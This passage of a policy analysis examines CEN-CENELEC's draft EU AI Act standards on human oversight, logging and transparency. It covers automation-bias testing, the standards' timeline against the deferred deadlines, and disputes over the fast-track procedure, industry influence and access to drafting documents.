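Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception could be wide, because police and border authorities are among the most likely users of such systems.

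The draft has over two pages on these systems. One subclause covers technical measures to prevent unreviewed identification outputs, which suggests that the system itself must block a match until the review is complete. Others cover the review process and interface, reviewers' independence and competency, and documentation. The headings do not show how the draft treats the exception.

How much the second reviewer adds depends on how independent the two reviewers' errors are. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict and always follows it, the rate stays at 10%. Hiding the verdict helps, but both reviewers still look at the same blurred photograph, and a close resemblance may fool them both. The true rate will therefore usually be between 1% and 10%.

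### Testing for automation bias

The draft goes beyond the Act's wording on awareness by including a subclause called "Testing for automation bias". This subclause is brief and begins on the same page as those on awareness and on interpreting outputs. The headings do not specify who runs the test, how often, or what result counts as a pass.

AESIA describes one way to do this, in which the provider builds in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In the pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor should notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The deployer uses the mode before release and in training. It must work only in a test environment, since a planted error in real use could injure a patient.

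Such a test measures behaviour, which a training certificate does not, but it needs many cases to be convincing. A doctor who misses 14% of wrong doses would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 20 planted errors. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a doctor would have to catch about 300 planted errors without a miss. If one proposal in twenty contained an error, that would mean reviewing about 6,000 proposals.

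Test conditions also affect the results. Doctors who know that a test contains errors will look harder for them, and in real use errors may be much rarer than one in twenty. A realistic test therefore needs a normal workload and errors that are no more obvious than real ones. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) identify a central difficulty, which is that empirical testing takes a lot of resources because people oversee AI in such different settings. They argue that checklists are simple but may be ineffective.

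### Can oversight give false assurance?

A requirement for human oversight can make a system more dangerous if everyone relies on an overseer who catches few errors. If the pump's manufacturer assumes that doctors will stop 90 of every 100 wrong doses but they stop only 50, five times as many wrong doses reach patients as the risk analysis predicts. The manufacturer may also have left out a technical safeguard because the doctor's oversight seemed to make it unnecessary. When something goes wrong, the doctor may be blamed despite having had 24 seconds to decide.

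The law firm DLA Piper warns that in high-volume work, a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them without anyone noticing. Its remedies include giving reviewers enough information to challenge an output, adding a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, and analysing how often people override the system. The override rate is easy to collect from a log, but it is ambiguous because a doctor who never overrides the pump may be inattentive, or the pump may be right every time. Planting errors and checking whether the doctor catches them can help distinguish the two cases.

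In the discussion under *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, a commenter doubted that many organisations would have employees supervise every AI-assisted decision. They expected dedicated AI agents to monitor the system and record opportunities to intervene. This would relieve overloaded reviewers, but Article 14 still requires that people can oversee the system, and people could come to trust the monitoring agent too much, as they can the system itself.

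The best reply to the worry about false assurance is that the draft seems to go beyond putting a person in place. It also has subclauses on reaction time, overload and testing for automation bias, and a provider who took them seriously would find out that 24 seconds is too short. These subclauses improve on the bare text of Article 14, but their value depends on the wording under each heading. An auditor will have evidence of how many errors people catch if "testing" requires trials with planted errors under a realistic workload, but if it allows a questionnaire about automation bias, the draft will produce the paperwork that critics fear.

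Even a good trial can go out of date. The provider may test the pump with well-rested doctors before release, and a hospital may later give each doctor twice as many patients. The draft's subclause on reviewing oversight assignments might require someone to notice the change. But if only the provider has to test, and only once, the hospital could keep relying on a result that no longer applies to its doctors.

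## The schedule and the disputes over the drafting

Part 1 is well behind its original schedule. According to the register entry for CEN-CENELEC's logging draft, it was due to go to enquiry by 12 February 2025, when it still covered transparency and human oversight as well. It went out on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late, and the planned publication date is 30 May 2027. The Serbian entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft gives 27 July 2026 as the end of the enquiry, after 60 days. (A label in the same entry gives the length as 12 weeks, which doesn't fit the dates and is probably left over from a template.)

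The German consultation on CEN-CENELEC's human oversight draft ran from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to DIN's entry for the draft. DIN dated that edition September 2026, a month after it came out. The German edition of the transparency draft is dated January 2027, so if DIN follows the same pattern, the consultation on it will open around early December 2026.

All these drafts are responses to the European Commission's standardisation request. In 2025 the Commission replaced the original version, M/593, with M/613. The new version covers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and obliges CEN and CENELEC to report on progress every six months. The Commission described these duties in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions.

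### A faster procedure and a later deadline

In February 2025, when Part 1 should have gone to enquiry, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards. According to the European Commission, they found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together. The Commission later urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delay.

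CEN and CENELEC responded with the exceptional measures of October 2025, chiefly the permission to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry.

The EU's legislators instead postponed the deadline through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026 and published on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, sixteen months later than before. The amendment therefore took effect six days before those rules would have started to apply. High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover has until August 2028.

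If CEN and CENELEC publish Part 1 on the planned date, about six months will remain before the first deadline and fourteen before the second. Providers can't use all of that time, because the Commission must first assess and cite the standard. The Commission has chosen to assess it with its own staff, mainly in its AI Office, rather than with outside consultants.

Part 1 also depends on the standards on risk management and AI system logging, which were both still drafts when Part 1 went to enquiry. The Commission could hardly treat Part 1 as complete until providers had final versions of those standards to follow.

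### The precedent of EN 18286

The best guide to the remaining time is EN 18286, the quality management standard, because it has already gone through every stage:

- The draft went out for consultation on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*.
- CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*.
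- The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. The process took 349 days, including 94 after adoption.

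The plan for Part 1 is slower. It allows 367 days from the start of the enquiry to publication, and a further 94 days for citation would bring the total to 461. This table applies both speeds to the three drafts:

| Draft | Start of consultation | Citation at the speed of EN 18286 | Citation at the speed planned for Part 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1, logging | 28 May 2026 | Mid-May 2027 | Early September 2027 |
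| Part 2, transparency | About early December 2026 (inferred) | Second half of November 2027 | March 2028 |
| Part 3, human oversight | 7 August 2026 (in Germany) | Late July 2027 | Mid-November 2027 |

These are rough estimates from a single precedent, but they suggest that logging will probably meet the December 2027 deadline and transparency may not. Even a citation in September would leave a provider only three months to adapt its logging, revise its documentation and complete a conformity assessment, so waiting for the citation before starting is a considerable risk.

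The three parts could also move faster than EN 18286. The logging draft cites EN 18286 as a final draft, so that standard probably went through the vote that the exceptional measures allow JTC 21 to skip. But a draft that attracts many objections could take longer.

If a standard is late, the law still applies, and providers must show compliance another way. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission said it was not planning to write common specifications at that stage but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

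In October 2026 the Commission proposed a law to replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. It would set clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests and allow interim outputs to be used to support conformity, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal aims to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe. The work on logging isn't unusually slow by comparison, since it is planned to finish about four years after the original request, but the Act's timetable allowed much less time than standard-setting normally takes.

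### Does skipping the final vote weaken consensus?

Most of the public criticism, including the dispute over the exceptional measures, concerns JTC 21 as a whole rather than the trustworthiness drafts. However, the measures could affect all of the drafts.

The final vote matters because the text can change after the enquiry. For example, the national bodies might approve Part 1 at enquiry even though several of them object to the rule on keeping logs after irreversible harm. If the working group then rewrote the rule, the bodies that liked the old version could not vote on the change under the faster procedure.

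The case for the measures is that the national bodies have already approved the draft, and that a consensus perfected in 2028 would be of little use to a company that must comply in 2027. If enough national bodies have serious reservations, they can also vote the draft down at enquiry, which rules out the shortcut.

This trade-off seems reasonable when the later changes are small, but it is harder to defend for a draft that still needs substantial work. The pressure to use the shortcut will be strongest for the drafts that are furthest behind. Consumer and worker organisations have no vote at either stage, but they lose a last chance to persuade the national bodies that do.

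### Do companies outweigh civil society?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, counted 143 participants in JTC 21. More than half came from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and 9% from civil society. The group included these figures in a set of questions that the European Commission (2025) answered that January.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a different count, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee. The Commission has no official statistics of its own.

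The two counts don't necessarily conflict. Academia and civil society made up 25% in the first, so for the second to hold as well, public authorities and independents would have to make up slightly more than another 25%. Some of those "independents" may be people whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as consultants. If so, the dispute is partly about whether a self-employed consultant represents the public. That depends on who the consultant's clients are, so the complaint to the Ombudsman asked for consultants to disclose them.

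The Commission also argues that a large role for industry is justified because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. These are good reasons to involve many engineers in the drafting, but weaker reasons to let companies decide how strict their own rules should be.

Civil society has some influence on the drafting. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Seventeen organisations have partner or liaison status in JTC 21 and can comment on drafts, according to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

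The problem is more likely to be a lack of staff time than a lack of seats. The EU gives an average of €366,000 a year to ETUC and €1.37 million to ANEC, and this money has to cover standards on every subject, not only AI. A large technology company can assign a full-time employee to a single draft. The European Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process remain obstacles for organisations like ETUC and ANEC, but says EU funding mostly offsets their costs.

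### Should a technical committee settle questions of fundamental rights?

In product safety law, engineers usually decide matters such as how hot a surface may get. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and decisions about those depend less on measurement. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, describe a dilemma for the EU, which has strong reasons to delegate detailed rules to private bodies but also needs to keep control of them because they are so political.

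The logging draft contains decisions of this kind. Interference with fundamental rights can trigger its rule on irreversible harm, so someone has to decide whether wrongly refusing a benefit causes irreversible harm if the authority pays the benefit a year later. Engineers have no special expertise on that question, and two providers could answer it differently while both following the draft.

The European Commission replies that the public authorities keep control at each stage. It issues the request, seven of its officials observe JTC 21's work, and it assesses the result before citation. Afterwards, a member state or the European Parliament can object formally. But the Commission also says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard matches the law and the drafters have followed the procedure. Where the law only requires a level of traceability "appropriate"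 to the system's purpose, the drafters therefore decide much of what counts as appropriate. A formal objection also comes late, and the Commission rules on it after having already approved the standard.

The Commission's checklist for assessing standards could make this harder. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting the law. Doing both is difficult when the law is vague. For example, the logging draft has a note on what traceability means "in the context of Article 12". The note looks a lot like interpretation, but without it an auditor would have no test for whether a log is good enough.

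Under the checklist, standards should also preferably set requirements on the product rather than on a company's competence or resources. This could be a problem for the human oversight draft, which has a subclause on the independence and competency of the people who review biometric matches. These aren't ordinary product properties, but the Commission may accept the subclause because Article 14 itself requires competent reviewers.

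### Adopt international standards or write European ones?

Adopting an existing international standard saves drafting time and lets a company that sells worldwide follow one set of rules instead of two. The objection is that ISO and IEC did not write their standards to fit the AI Act.

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management systems, did not meet Article 17 of the Act, which deals with quality management. JTC 21 therefore had to write a European standard, EN 18286. The Commission ruled this way because ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act differ fundamentally in the purpose of the management system and in the meaning of "risk". ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. If a bank's system wrongly rejects poor applicants, the bank may lose very little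 money, so the risk could be small by ISO's definition but serious under the Act.

The choice is less stark for the trustworthiness drafts. Part 1 leaves most of the technical detail to ISO/IEC 24970, which is sensible because timestamps work the same way in every jurisdiction, while the purposes of logging depend on the law. However, a delay or later change in the international standard can affect the European one.

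### Paid standards and closed meetings

CEN and CENELEC finance their work partly by selling standards. The price of a single draft is modest for a company, but charging for access matters more once a standard has legal effect. The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott* (2016). In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them.

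The European Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards that form part of EU law, but holds that this duty begins only when a standard is cited. By that reasoning, the duty has applied to EN 18286 since October 2026 but does not yet apply to the trustworthiness drafts. The Commission says it must refuse requests for preparatory documents until a draft is cited, because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. It adds that anyone can review and comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

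The enquiry shows what the committee proposes but not who argued for it. CEN-CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the organisations that cooperate in the work, and the code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who said what. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. This request was not about the trustworthiness drafts, which belong to Working Group 4. The Commission answered that it did not hold such documents. That answer was narrow, because the Commission later told the Ombudsman that five AI Office officials have access to the committee's folders on CEN-CENELEC's platform, although the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert.

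The group complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July 2025. It wanted the European Commission to publish minutes, working documents and experts' affiliations, and to apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission objected that the rules on conflicts of interest would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why those companies' experts should remain unnamed, since a committee could let a company's engineer take part and still publish the engineer's employer.

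Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had left open whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness.

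The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the finished standards was meaningful. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's news item of 27 November, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), describes this encouragement as a request.

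The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to act on the suggestions. If the Commission chooses to act, a standardisation request is an obvious way to do it. M/613 already requires reports on who takes part, and a future request could also require CEN and CENELEC to publish affiliations and minutes. Any such change would come too late for the enquiry on logging, which was due to close four months before the decision.
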